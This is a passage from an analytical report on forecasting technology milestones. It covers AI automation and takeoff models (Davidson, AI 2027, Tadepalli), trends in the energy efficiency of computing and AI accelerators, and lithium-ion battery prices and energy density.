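Without the research speed-up, moving the start from 5% to 50% shortens the transition by about half under the first assumption and by three-quarters under the second. The speed-up increases the effect of moving the start, because the later part of the gap passes fastest.

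For low shares, the second curve is more believable. It reaches 1% at about 4 × 10^24 operations, close to the size of the largest training run in 2022, when Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of tasks. On the first curve, AI automates nothing until 10^31 operations. The 5% starting point could therefore be much further back than it is on the first curve.

### Weighting tasks by AI research

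Davidson also runs the forecast with tasks in software and hardware research instead of tasks across the whole economy. The median time to go from 20% to 100% of tasks rises from 2.9 years to 4.3, although his simulations allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already have automated most of AI research and be improving quickly as a result. A gap measured from 20% of research tasks begins before this speed-up, so it includes more of the slow period, even though AI reaches both milestones earlier in research than in the economy.

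### A shorter transition that ends later

Defining the start of the gap as 50% instead of 20% narrows the gap without changing the date when AI will be able to do everything. If a forecaster keeps the 20% milestone but concludes that AI needs more effective compute to reach it, the gap also narrows, but that date moves later.

Suppose the target stays at 10^36 operations and effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, then 2.5 times as fast, the average speed-up in Davidson's simulations. If the 20% milestone is at 10^32, the last four orders of magnitude take 3.2 years. If it is at 10^34, growth from 10^32 to 10^34 takes four years without AI's help, and the last two orders of magnitude take 1.6 years. The transition is half as long, but AI reaches the target 2.4 years later. Davidson found about the same ratio in the full model, where shortening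 the transition by two years delayed the target by three.

A short transition is therefore not evidence that the transition will come early. Someone who expects AI to be of little use until just before it can do everything should forecast a sudden transition, and also a late one if the difficulty of the target is fixed.

### Objections to the model

One reviewer argued that the formula omits data, which lawsuits and machine-written text could make scarcer. The reviewer also argued that large research teams duplicate more of each other's work than the model assumes. Increasing the penalty for duplication moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2045. The reviewer also pointed out that a company may replace a worker with AI that produces less if the savings outweigh the lost output, in which case output would rise by less than the model predicts.

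Davidson had already listed missing data as a limitation, which could make the transition slower or faster depending on how quickly companies can collect more. Partly because of such delays, he personally estimates that the transition will take about 30% longer than it does in the simulation. He also defines automation more strictly than the reviewer, counting a task as automated only once AI at least matches people's output. If companies switch to AI before then, changes in employment will not line up with the model's milestones.

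Davidson himself raises the further objection that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, as AI Impacts found, so it might also need more than a few years to cross the range for most paid work. He answers partly that those histories start with beginners, who aren't paid to play, and that the range among professionals is much narrower. He also points to faster-growing investment and to AI's help with research, but he treats the conflict as unresolved.

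### AI 2027's years of human research

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, measure each gap by how long a company's human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI, with computing power and staff held fixed. They divide their estimate of this time by a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithms improve when AI does some of the research.

The forecast starts from AI 2027's superhuman coder, which it assumes arrives in March 2027. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a lead of this kind in every cognitive task.

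| Gap | Years of human research (80% range) | Multiplier at start and end | Forecast wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

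Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to go about 100 times faster, but the multiplier is only 5 at the start because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run.

Take the first gap. Four years of human research would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at 25. Since the multiplier rises along the way, the answer lies in between. If it rises from a to b by the same factor for each equal part of the work, H years of human research take

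T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

which is 0.40 years for H = 4, a = 5 and b = 25. Including the 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about 0.34, in line with the published 0.3. The formula also gives the published waits for the other two gaps.

The next table gives the wait in months for the first gap as both inputs vary. The human research time is set to its median and to each end of its 80% range. The multipliers are set to their central values and to each end of the 90% ranges that Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated, which are 3.4 to 10 for the coder and 8 to 139 for the researcher.

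| Years of human research | Multiplier 3.4 to 8 | Multiplier 5 to 25 | Multiplier 10 to 139 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 24 | 12 | 4.2 |

The wait ranges from under three weeks to two years. It is proportional to the human research time. It depends more on the starting multiplier than the ending one, because most of the calendar time passes while progress is slow. Doubling the starting multiplier from 5 to 10 cuts the central estimate of the wait by 34%, compared with 21% for doubling the ending multiplier from 25 to 50.

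The second multiplier is the harder one to estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 417 by multiplying together the effects of the separate ways AI researchers could help. Two other methods, based on small surveys, gave them 24 and 26. They rejected 417 because it felt too high. Using it would lower the central estimate of the first gap from 4.8 months to 2.1.

The 19 years for the second gap come from an argument about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes a total of 10 years of human research to build an automated researcher of median ability, and 5 more to match the best. Going from 10 to 15 multiplies the total research effort by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to 33.75, an increase of 18.75 years. If the earlier step took 10 years instead of 5, the total would have to grow from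 20 years to 80, making the next gap 60 years. With the same multipliers, the wait would rise from 0.3 years to 0.9.

Forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that this gap would take fewer years of human research, 11.5, but more calendar time, one year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The ratio is rough because there were only three forecasters, but it suggests that they and Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree more about how much AI would speed up research than about how much research remains. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

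### Efficiency, capability and METR's window

Neither forecast takes its rate of progress from METR's horizons. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper does, but to answer a different question, whether AI research would keep accelerating by itself if computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Tadepalli also uses the term "effective compute", but for the computation that runs AI researchers multiplied by how much work they get out of it, which excludes training computation.

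In the model, research accelerates only if two returns are both above 1. The efficiency return is how many times AI's output per unit of computation doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If this return is too low, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The capability return is how many times the limit on total output doubles for each doubling of research effort. This limit exists because some tasks can be done only by people, however much AI labour there is.

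The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. The capability return is

k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

where g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon and g_R that of research staff, 0.86. The exponent k, 1.31, converts horizon growth into the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. The factor s is the part of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, 0.46, and σ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of it on another, 0.61. With g_h at 1.93, the return is 3.45.

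The 1.93 is ln 2 × 365 / 131, where 131 days is METR's doubling time since 2023. Using the 196-day doubling time for 2019–2025 instead lowers g_h to 1.29 and the capability return to 2.3. The capability return is still well above 1 and higher than the efficiency return, so the central conclusion holds. It would reverse only if the horizon took more than about 420 days to double.

The length of the window matters more when the other inputs vary. The lowest k that Tadepalli tests, 0.52, lowers the capability return to 1.37 by itself. Combined with the longer window, it lowers the return to 0.92, and research no longer accelerates. The longer window would reduce the median capability return across all the simulations from 2.01 to 1.34. Judging by the published spread, the share of simulations with a return above 1 would fall from 85% to about two-thirds.

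Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis attributes almost none of the uncertainty to horizon growth, but it varies g_h only between 1.57 and 2.36, the range implied by METR's confidence interval for the post-2023 fit. The long-run rate of 1.29 is outside that range, so the analysis covers measurement error within one fit window but not the choice of window.

A good reason to prefer the shorter window is that the figures for research staff mostly cover the period since late 2022. Dividing horizon growth since 2019 by staff growth since 2022 would mix two periods. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar problem with the efficiency figures, the main one of which covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

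The definition of efficiency has a larger effect than the window. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 a year pools four estimates. If efficiency is measured by the fall in the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, the rate is 1.17 a year and the efficiency return is 1.36. Counting only training improvements that help equally at every scale lowers the rate to 0.09 and the return to 0.10. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether research accelerates.

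The length of the gap can also depend heavily on the last few per cent of a target. In the model, the human-only share shrinks by a constant proportion each year and never reaches zero, so AI never reaches Davidson's target of automating 100% of research tasks. If the pattern held from the point at which AI had automated 20% of tasks, the human-only share would fall from 80% to 1% in 1.7 years with the post-2023 window and 2.6 years with the longer one. Going from 99% automated to 99.9% would take another 0.9 or 1.4 years, respectively.

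## Energy efficiency of computing: peak use, typical use and physical limits

Data on the energy efficiency of computers go back to ENIAC in 1946, much further than METR's time horizons, which start with GPT-2 in 2019. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) estimated how many computations machines could do per kilowatt-hour, from ENIAC to the PCs and servers of 2009. The number doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law.

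The study measured each machine's efficiency as the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load, divided by the electricity it used in that hour. Most of the performance figures came from the economist William Nordhaus. An earlier version, Koomey, Berard and colleagues' *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (2009), lists 76 machines and fits separate trends to parts of the record.

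| Years | Machines | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–1958 | 10 | 1.35 years |
| 1958–1963 | 19 | 1.18 years |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 years |
| 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 years |
| 1946–2009 | 76 | 1.57 years |

The estimated doubling time for 1958–1963 means little on its own, because its 95% interval runs from seven months to 463 years. Transistors were replacing vacuum tubes in that period, and machines from the same year could differ a hundredfold in efficiency.

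The doubling time for the whole record is longer than for any part of it. In 1981, the trend line fitted to 1946–1981 is about 13 times higher than the line fitted to 1981–2009. The later line starts with home computers such as the Commodore 64, which in 1982 did fewer computations per kilowatt-hour than the Cray-1 supercomputer had in 1976. Adding this new kind of machine to the record slowed the measured trend, although no existing technology had become less efficient.

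### The slowdown after 2000

In *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016), Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD revised the doubling time, reporting that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. Their article from the previous year gave 2.7 years, according to Koomey (2015) in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”*.

The slowdown was already present in the 2011 data. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he hadn't looked closely at the years after 2000 and got the 2.6-year figure by reanalysing the same machines. A break found in hindsight needs a formal test or new evidence. AMD's own figures for 2008–2016 provided some new evidence, falling almost exactly on the slower trend. Koomey attributes the change to the end of Dennard scaling, which had let engineers shrink transistors without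 increasing the power used per unit of chip area.

A thousandfold gain takes 9.97 doublings, which is 15.6 years at the old rate and 25.9 years at the new, slower rate. Counting from 2000, the old rate reaches that gain around 2016 and the new rate around 2026. By 2016, the new rate gives a gain of about 70-fold.

An analyst in 2000 would have had good reason to expect the earlier date. A line fitted to the 47 machines from 2000 or earlier in the 2009 list also gives a doubling time of 1.57 years. Adding the 29 later machines changes the doubling time by less than 1%, so someone who kept refitting the whole record would have missed the slowdown.

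The 2009 list is long enough to test the forecast over about eight years. The geometric mean efficiency was 1.0 × 10^14 computations per kilowatt-hour for nine machines from 2000 and 2001, and 8.7 × 10^14 for 11 machines from 2008 and 2009. The two groups are 7.6 years apart on average. At the old rate, efficiency would have risen 28-fold in that time, but it rose 8.6-fold, doubling every 2.4 years.

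The size of the error also depends on where the analyst starts. A forecast that starts from the actual machines of 2000 and 2001 is 3.3 times too high, while one that starts from the fitted line is 1.8 times too high, because those machines were already well above the line. The second forecast is closer by luck, since its starting level was too low and partly offset a growth rate that was too high.

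The energy efficiency of supercomputers has improved at an intermediate rate. In *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes about 23 years. They studied 9,682 machines from the TOP500 lists of the fastest computers, according to the University of Granada's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*.

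### Efficiency in typical use

Most computers spend little time at full load. Koomey and Naffziger put the typical share at 1–2%, so a laptop's electricity use depends mainly on the power it draws while idle or asleep. They therefore track a second measure, *typical-use efficiency*, which divides a computer's maximum speed by its average power over a year. If a computer runs at full load for a share u of the time and idles for the rest, its average power is

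u × P(full) + (1 − u) × P(idle)

Engineers can reduce idle power by switching off unused processor cores and disks, even if the transistors get no better. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook chips doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. The typical-use efficiency of servers, with power at 10% load taken as the average, also doubled every 1.7 years from 2009 to 2016, while their efficiency at full load doubled every 2.9 years.

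Suppose a computer draws 50 watts at full load, where it spends 2% of its time, and 10 watts while idle, for an average of 10.8 watts. Its successor, 2.6 years later, is twice as fast at the same full-load power and idles at 5 watts, so full-load efficiency has doubled. If the successor also spends 2% of its time at full load, it does twice the work on an average of 5.9 watts. Typical-use efficiency has therefore risen 3.7-fold, or one doubling every 1.4 years.

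These faster gains can't last, because if each new model repeats the same improvements, idle power soon becomes a small part of the total. By the sixth new model, typical-use efficiency is doubling every 2.2 years, and the doubling time keeps rising towards 2.6. Koomey and Naffziger expected the same slowdown in laptops in the decade after 2016.

The measure also assumes that a computer twice as fast does twice as much work in a year, but someone who buys a faster laptop may do no more work on it than before. If the successor in the example does the same work as its predecessor, it runs at full load only 1% of the time and averages 5.45 watts. Yearly energy use then roughly halves in 2.6 years, so the advantage over the full-load trend disappears. A forecast of battery life should use this second definition, yearly energy use for a fixed amount of work, unless people give their computers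 more to do.

### AI accelerators

Koomey and Naffziger found that the full-load trend was the relevant one for servers that stay busy, such as those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It is also the better guide for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, when they stay busy.

Accelerator efficiency is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per joule. This equals FLOP per second per watt, because one watt is one joule per second. Operations differ in *precision*, the number of bits that represent each number. Sixteen-bit operations (FP16) are common in AI, and newer chips also offer 8-bit and 4-bit operations, which use less energy but carry less information.

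Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, calculated the energy per operation of data-centre chips by dividing their rated power by their peak throughput. A trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on NVIDIA's P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. The fitted trend is a 31% fall in energy per operation each year, so operations per joule rise 45% a year and double every 1.9 years.

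Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a similar doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, with data from 2026, still reports an improvement of roughly 40% a year.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the period used for the fit. Efficiency doubled every 1.2 years from the P100 to the A100, but every 2.6 years from the A100 to the B200, the same as Koomey's rate for ordinary computers after 2000. The first interval includes a one-time gain from tensor cores, which NVIDIA added after the P100 to perform the matrix multiplications that AI models rely on.

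Zheng and colleagues also measured each chip at the lowest precision it supports. Measured this way, energy per operation fell by 42% a year, so efficiency doubled every 1.3 years. A thousandfold gain would take 13 years at this rate and 19 at the 16-bit rate. But part of the faster gain comes from replacing large operations with smaller ones, and a chip that already uses 4-bit numbers can halve their size only twice more before reaching a single bit.

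The rate changes again if the measure is useful output. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tracks the accuracy of language models that people can run on local chips. Better hardware improved accuracy per watt by a factor of 1.7 and accuracy per joule by a factor of 5.9. The gain per joule is larger mostly because better chips finish sooner, so they use less energy even at the same power.

Peak figures also leave out losses in operation. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) describes how running language models makes chips work in synchronised bursts. The resulting power spikes force manufacturers to leave a safety margin, which lowers efficiency. A chip's rated figure also excludes the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, draws 120 kilowatts including networking and other processors, or 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator.

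### How far efficiency can go

In 1985, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10^11 times more efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that efficiency had improved by a factor of 4 × 10^4 by 2009. The remaining factor of 2.5 million is about 21 doublings, which would take until about 2042 if each doubling took 1.57 years, or until about 2064 if each took 2.6 years.

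Feynman gave his figure as a ratio to the computers of his day. Other possible final milestones are stated in physical units that differ from one another.

The *Landauer limit* is the least energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Converting the limit to FLOP per joule requires specifying how many bits each operation erases.

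Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated a practical limit for present chip technology, CMOS. To work reliably, they argue, a transistor must use 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. An ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. The chip must also charge the wires that connect the transistors, at a cost per operation of

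capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew every input at random from its range and added the two energies. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

They then converted this limit to 16-bit operations to compare it with NVIDIA's H100 at that precision. Long multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes about n² one-bit products, so a 16-bit multiplication takes (16/4)² = 16 times as many as a 4-bit one. The 16-bit limit is therefore 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Without this conversion, the ratio would be over 3,300, which adds four doublings, or eight years at two years per doubling.

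The conversion is an assumption. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, the factor would be 4 instead of 16, and the limit would be two doublings further away.

*Brain efficiency* is the least well-defined of the three milestones, because it isn't clear what counts as one operation in a brain, or at what precision. Ho and colleagues note that 4 bits is in line with existing estimates. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the brain at about 10^18 operations per second and 4 × 10^16 operations per joule, which implies a power of 25 watts.

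The table measures each gap from the B200, which does 2.3 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, and assumes that efficiency doubles every two years from 2024. For the Landauer limit, it also assumes that a 4-bit operation erases 30 bits, one for each transistor switched in the leanest design that Ho and colleagues consider.

| Milestone | Original unit | 16-bit operations per joule | Gain needed | Wait |
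| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMOS limit | 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130 times | 14 years |
| Brain, if its operations are 4-bit | 4 × 10^16 operations per joule | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1,100 times | 20 years |
| Brain, if its operations are 16-bit | 4 × 10^16 operations per joule | 4 × 10^16 | 18,000 times | 28 years |
| Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased | 7 × 10^17 | 320,000 times | 37 years |

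Shifting the CMOS limit by one standard deviation changes the 14-year estimate to 9 or 19 years. Using the slower growth rate from the A100 to the B200 changes it to 18 years, so the growth rate and the limit are about equally important sources of uncertainty.

The milestones in the last three rows lie beyond the central estimate of what CMOS can do, so their waits are not realistic forecasts for present chips. Reaching them would probably take a different technology, such as reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so isn't subject to the Landauer limit in the same way. The past growth rate of CMOS chips gives little information about how quickly a replacement would improve. The brain milestone could also be much closer than the table shows. If the brain does 10^17 operations per second instead of 10^18, the milestone is 3.3 doublings nearer, and on the 4-bit reading it falls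 just within the CMOS limit.

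## Lithium-ion batteries: price, energy density and what is being bought

The price, weight and size of lithium-ion batteries per unit of energy stored have fallen at different rates. Sellers quote price in dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. *Specific energy* (energy per kilogram) matters when a vehicle has to carry the battery, and *energy density* (energy per litre) matters when the battery has to fit inside a phone.

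Price and energy density can each be measured for a *cell*, the smallest working unit, or for a *pack*, which combines many cells with a casing, wiring and control electronics. The other parts add cost, weight and volume but store no energy, so a pack costs more per kilowatt-hour than its cells and stores less energy per kilogram and per litre.

### Ziegler and Trancik's measurements

Earlier studies of cell prices relied on series that fell by between 8.8% and 29% a year. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) tried to reconcile these series in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*. In a preprint with the same title (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020), they extended each series at its own rate and got forecast dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells at $75 per kilowatt-hour, and from 2015 to 2042 for cells at $20.

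They collected 25 series of cell prices and converted them all to 2018 dollars per kilowatt-hour. They traced figures to their original sources where they could, and left out series that clearly derived from others. They separated cylindrical cells, which tend to be cheaper, from averages over all shapes. Where reliable series overlapped, they took the average. They built series for market size in a similar way from 27 counts of cells made or sold, but when sources disagreed on the count for all shapes, they used the highest.

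To measure performance, Ziegler and Trancik compiled 1,716 records of individual cells from 1990 to 2019 and took the 98th percentile for each year. This tracks the best cells on the market without letting one exceptional product set the trend. The price series, however, describes an average cell. To calculate the average energy density of the cells people bought, they would have needed sales data, which they didn't have.

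The table gives their results for 1992–2016. "Service" is a cell's energy capacity multiplied by its energy per litre, so a cell that holds the same energy in half the space provides twice the service.

| Fall in price | All cells | Cylindrical cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per kilowatt-hour, each year | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Per kilowatt-hour, each doubling of the cumulative market | 20.4% | 24.0% |
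| Per unit of service, each year | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| Per unit of service, each doubling of the cumulative market | 26.6% | 30.9% |

For all cells, the price halves in 4.9 years, or in 3.7 years if energy per litre is counted. The corresponding yearly rates of decline are 0.140 and 0.188 in log points. The difference of 0.047 is the growth rate of energy per litre, about 4.8% a year.

The size of the adjustment depends on how much the buyer values a smaller battery. Ziegler and Trancik gave energy capacity and energy per litre equal weight because they had no survey of preferences. Giving energy per litre half the weight of capacity would make the yearly fall 15.1%, and giving it double the weight would make it 20.9%. For a battery in a field beside a solar farm, the weight on energy per litre should be close to zero, which leaves the yearly fall close to the original 13.1%.

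Some of the price series come from industry consultants who may have used one another's figures, so the 25 series could contain fewer independent measurements than they seem to.

### When did batteries reach $100?

BloombergNEF, a research firm, has tracked pack prices since 2010. Its latest survey, published on 1 December 2026, puts the average at $117 per kilowatt-hour, up 5% on the year before. According to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that price includes transport and tariffs as well as the cells, modules and pack.

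A forecast that "batteries will cost $100 per kilowatt-hour" could have come true in 2020 or not yet, depending on which packs count. BloombergNEF found some packs below $100 in 2020, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. Most of the later dates in this table come from BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

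| What the buyer gets | First below $100 | Latest price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest packs on the market | 2020 or earlier | $50 (2025) |
| Average pack in China | 2024 or earlier | $88 (2026) |
| Average electric-car pack | 2024 | $104 (2026) |
| Average pack for stationary storage | 2025 | $89 (2026) |
| Average pack worldwide, all uses | not yet | $117 (2026) |
| Average pack in North America | not yet | $145 (2026) |

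The $50 figure is the lowest pack price that McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* reports from the 2025 survey. A storage project has to buy more than packs. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) puts the average complete system at $117 in 2025, when the packs alone cost $70.

The average price of electric-car battery packs fell below $100 per kWh and then rose above it again, so a forecast should say whether the price has to stay below the target. Inflation accounts for part of the reversal. The average was $99 in the 2025 survey and $104 in 2026, but the reported rise was only 2%. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) uses that percentage to calculate a 2025 price of about $102 in 2026 dollars, which is above the $100 milestone.

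Comparing the headline figures from successive surveys also gives the wrong rate. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives averages of $115 for 2024 and $108 for 2025, a fall of 6%. The reported fall is 8% because BloombergNEF adjusts earlier prices for inflation. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 average from the 2026 survey as $111, which is 2.8% higher for the same packs.

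Inflation matters more when prices fall slowly. Suppose the average pack gets 5% cheaper each year in real terms, starting from $117, and inflation stays at 2.8%. The price reaches $100 in 2026 dollars after 3.1 years, but takes 6.6 years to reach $100 in nominal dollars.

Average battery prices can move in opposite directions in different regions even when manufacturers use the same technology. In 2026, tariffs and the cost of local production raised the North American average by 16%, while competition and access to cheaper Chinese batteries lowered the European average by 4%. A forecast based on North American prices therefore depends partly on trade policy.

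A price milestone comes two or three years later if it is defined by the price of packs rather than cells. In 2026, electric-car cells averaged $78 per kilowatt-hour and packs $104. If both prices fell by Ziegler and Trancik's 13.1% a year, packs would reach any given price two years after cells did. For lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cheaper chemistry, cells were $58 and packs $88, so the delay would be three years.

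But the rest of the pack may not get cheaper as fast as the cells. If it stayed at $26 per kilowatt-hour, halving the price of an electric-car pack to $52 would require cell prices to fall by two-thirds, from $78 to $26. That would take 7.8 years if cell prices fell 13.1% a year, compared with 4.9 years if the price of the whole pack fell at that rate.

The long-run trend suggests that the worldwide average price should reach $100 soon. Prices fell from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or 16% a year, and at that rate they would fall from $117 to $100 in 11 months. That rate is faster than Ziegler and Trancik's 13.1%, but it is for packs instead of cells and is based on data that start 18 years later. Including the 2026 survey lowers the long-run rate to about 15%.

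Short-term forecasts have missed by more than the remaining gap. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected an average of $105 for 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The actual price was 11% higher, or 8% higher in 2025 dollars. An earlier BloombergNEF forecast had the average falling to $101 by 2023, but it was $139 that year. Evelina Stoikou, who leads the firm's battery research, told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the near term but typically don't change their course over five or ten years. The firm now expects prices to fall more gradually than in the past.

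### Improvement per year and per doubling

A *learning rate* is the percentage by which price falls each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. With a learning rate L, an increase in cumulative production from X₀ to X changes the price from P₀ to

P = P₀ × (1 − L)^(log₂(X/X₀))

This formula contains no dates. To get one, a forecaster has to predict how much the industry will produce each year.

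Ziegler and Trancik found a learning rate of 20.4% when they measured the market in number of cells and 18.9% when they measured it in units of energy. The energy-based rate is lower because newer cells tend to hold more energy, so the market doubled more times in energy than in cells during the same fall in price. Forecasts of battery demand usually use gigawatt-hours, so 18.9% is the right rate to use with them.

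If the price falls 18.9% with each doubling of cumulative production, halving it takes 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold increase in the total. How long this takes depends on demand. The next table shows the wait for a halving under different future growth rates. It assumes that annual output has grown by 30% a year until now, so that cumulative production equals 4.3 years of current output.

| Future growth in annual output | Years until the price halves |
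| --- | --- |
| 30% | 8.7 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 16 |
| None | 39 |

Recent growth has been near the top of this range. Wissen Research's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Set for Strong Growth* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that demand for vehicle batteries rose by nearly 30% in 2025. BloombergNEF expects new stationary storage to grow by 45% in 2026, to 535 gigawatt-hours, but by 19% in 2027, based on the figures in pv magazine's *BNEF prognostiziert 209 Gigawatt neue Batteriespeicher-Leistung weltweit 2027* (2026).

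Even the shortest wait in the table is much longer than the 4.9 years implied by a fall of 13.1% a year. Between 1992 and 2016, cumulative production grew by about two-thirds of a doubling each year. Growth of 30% a year gives only 0.38 doublings, and the same learning rate then lowers prices by 7.6% a year. A forecaster who extends the 13.1% rate assumes that something will replace the very fast market growth of those decades.

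Cylindrical cells show why a yearly rate of price decline and a learning rate aren't interchangeable. Their price fell about as fast each year as the price of all cells, but their market grew by only 3.4 orders of magnitude since 1992, compared with 4.1 for all cells. A similar yearly fall over fewer doublings gives a higher learning rate. Applying the 24% learning rate for cylindrical cells to a forecast of demand for all cells would therefore give dates that are too early.

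The estimated learning rate also depends on which years are used for the fit. Published rates for small lithium-ion cells range from 14% to 30%. Halving the price takes a 24-fold rise in cumulative production at 14%, but less than a fourfold rise at 30%. Ziegler and Trancik calculated a rate for every period of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016, using one price series for all cells and another for cylindrical cells. Their results covered nearly all the published values.

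It is also unclear whether production makes batteries cheaper. Lower prices increase demand, so part of the correlation may come from price cuts leading to more production. Prices also fell by 40.1% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings, which was the closest fit of all. Production and patents both rose over time for most of the period, so battery data alone can't show whether a forecaster should extrapolate from time, production or patents. That choice needs evidence from many technologies.

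### From 250 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram

Suppose a cell holds 250 watt-hours per kilogram and the target is 500. The first three rows of the table use illustrative rates. The last two use measured rates, based on Ziegler and Trancik's finding that the best cells rose from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in 1991 to over 250 in 2018.

| Progress | Wait |
| --- | --- |
| 3% a year (illustrative) | 23 years |
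| 5% a year (illustrative) | 14 years |
| 7.5 watt-hours per kilogram a year (illustrative) | 33 years |
| 4.3% a year (measured) | 16 years |
| 6.3 watt-hours per kilogram a year (measured) | 40 years |

Both measured rates come from the same two readings. Projected from 2018, energy density reaches the target in about 2034 if it grows by a constant percentage each year, and in about 2058 if it grows by a constant number of watt-hours per kilogram. Within the record, the two projections differ most near the middle. For 2004, the percentage curve gives about 140 watt-hours per kilogram and the straight line about 160, so yearly data could help a forecaster choose between them.

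The 2018 figure also needs to be more exact than "over 250" watt-hours per kilogram. If the best cells then held 270, past growth was 4.6% a year and the remaining gap was smaller, so the wait at steady percentage growth falls from 16.4 years to 13.7.

Energy per litre grew slightly faster, from about 200 watt-hours to over 700 in the same period, or 4.7% a year. At that rate, it would take 15 years to double. A phone maker concerned with volume and an aircraft maker concerned with weight should therefore expect "density" to double at different dates, even when they use the same cells.

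Energy density also differs between cells and packs. Suppose that cells make up 70% of a pack's weight. A pack with 500 watt-hours per kilogram then needs cells with 714. If energy density grows by 4.3% a year, it takes 25 years to get there from cells with 250. Measuring both milestones in packs would bring the wait back to 16 years, provided that the cells' share of the weight stayed the same.

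### Ceilings and changes of chemistry

None of these waits accounts for a limit on energy density. The energy a cell can store is the charge its electrodes can hold multiplied by the voltage between them, and both depend on the electrode materials. Engineers can make the other parts thinner and fit in more active material, but a cell can't hold more energy per kilogram than its active material does alone.

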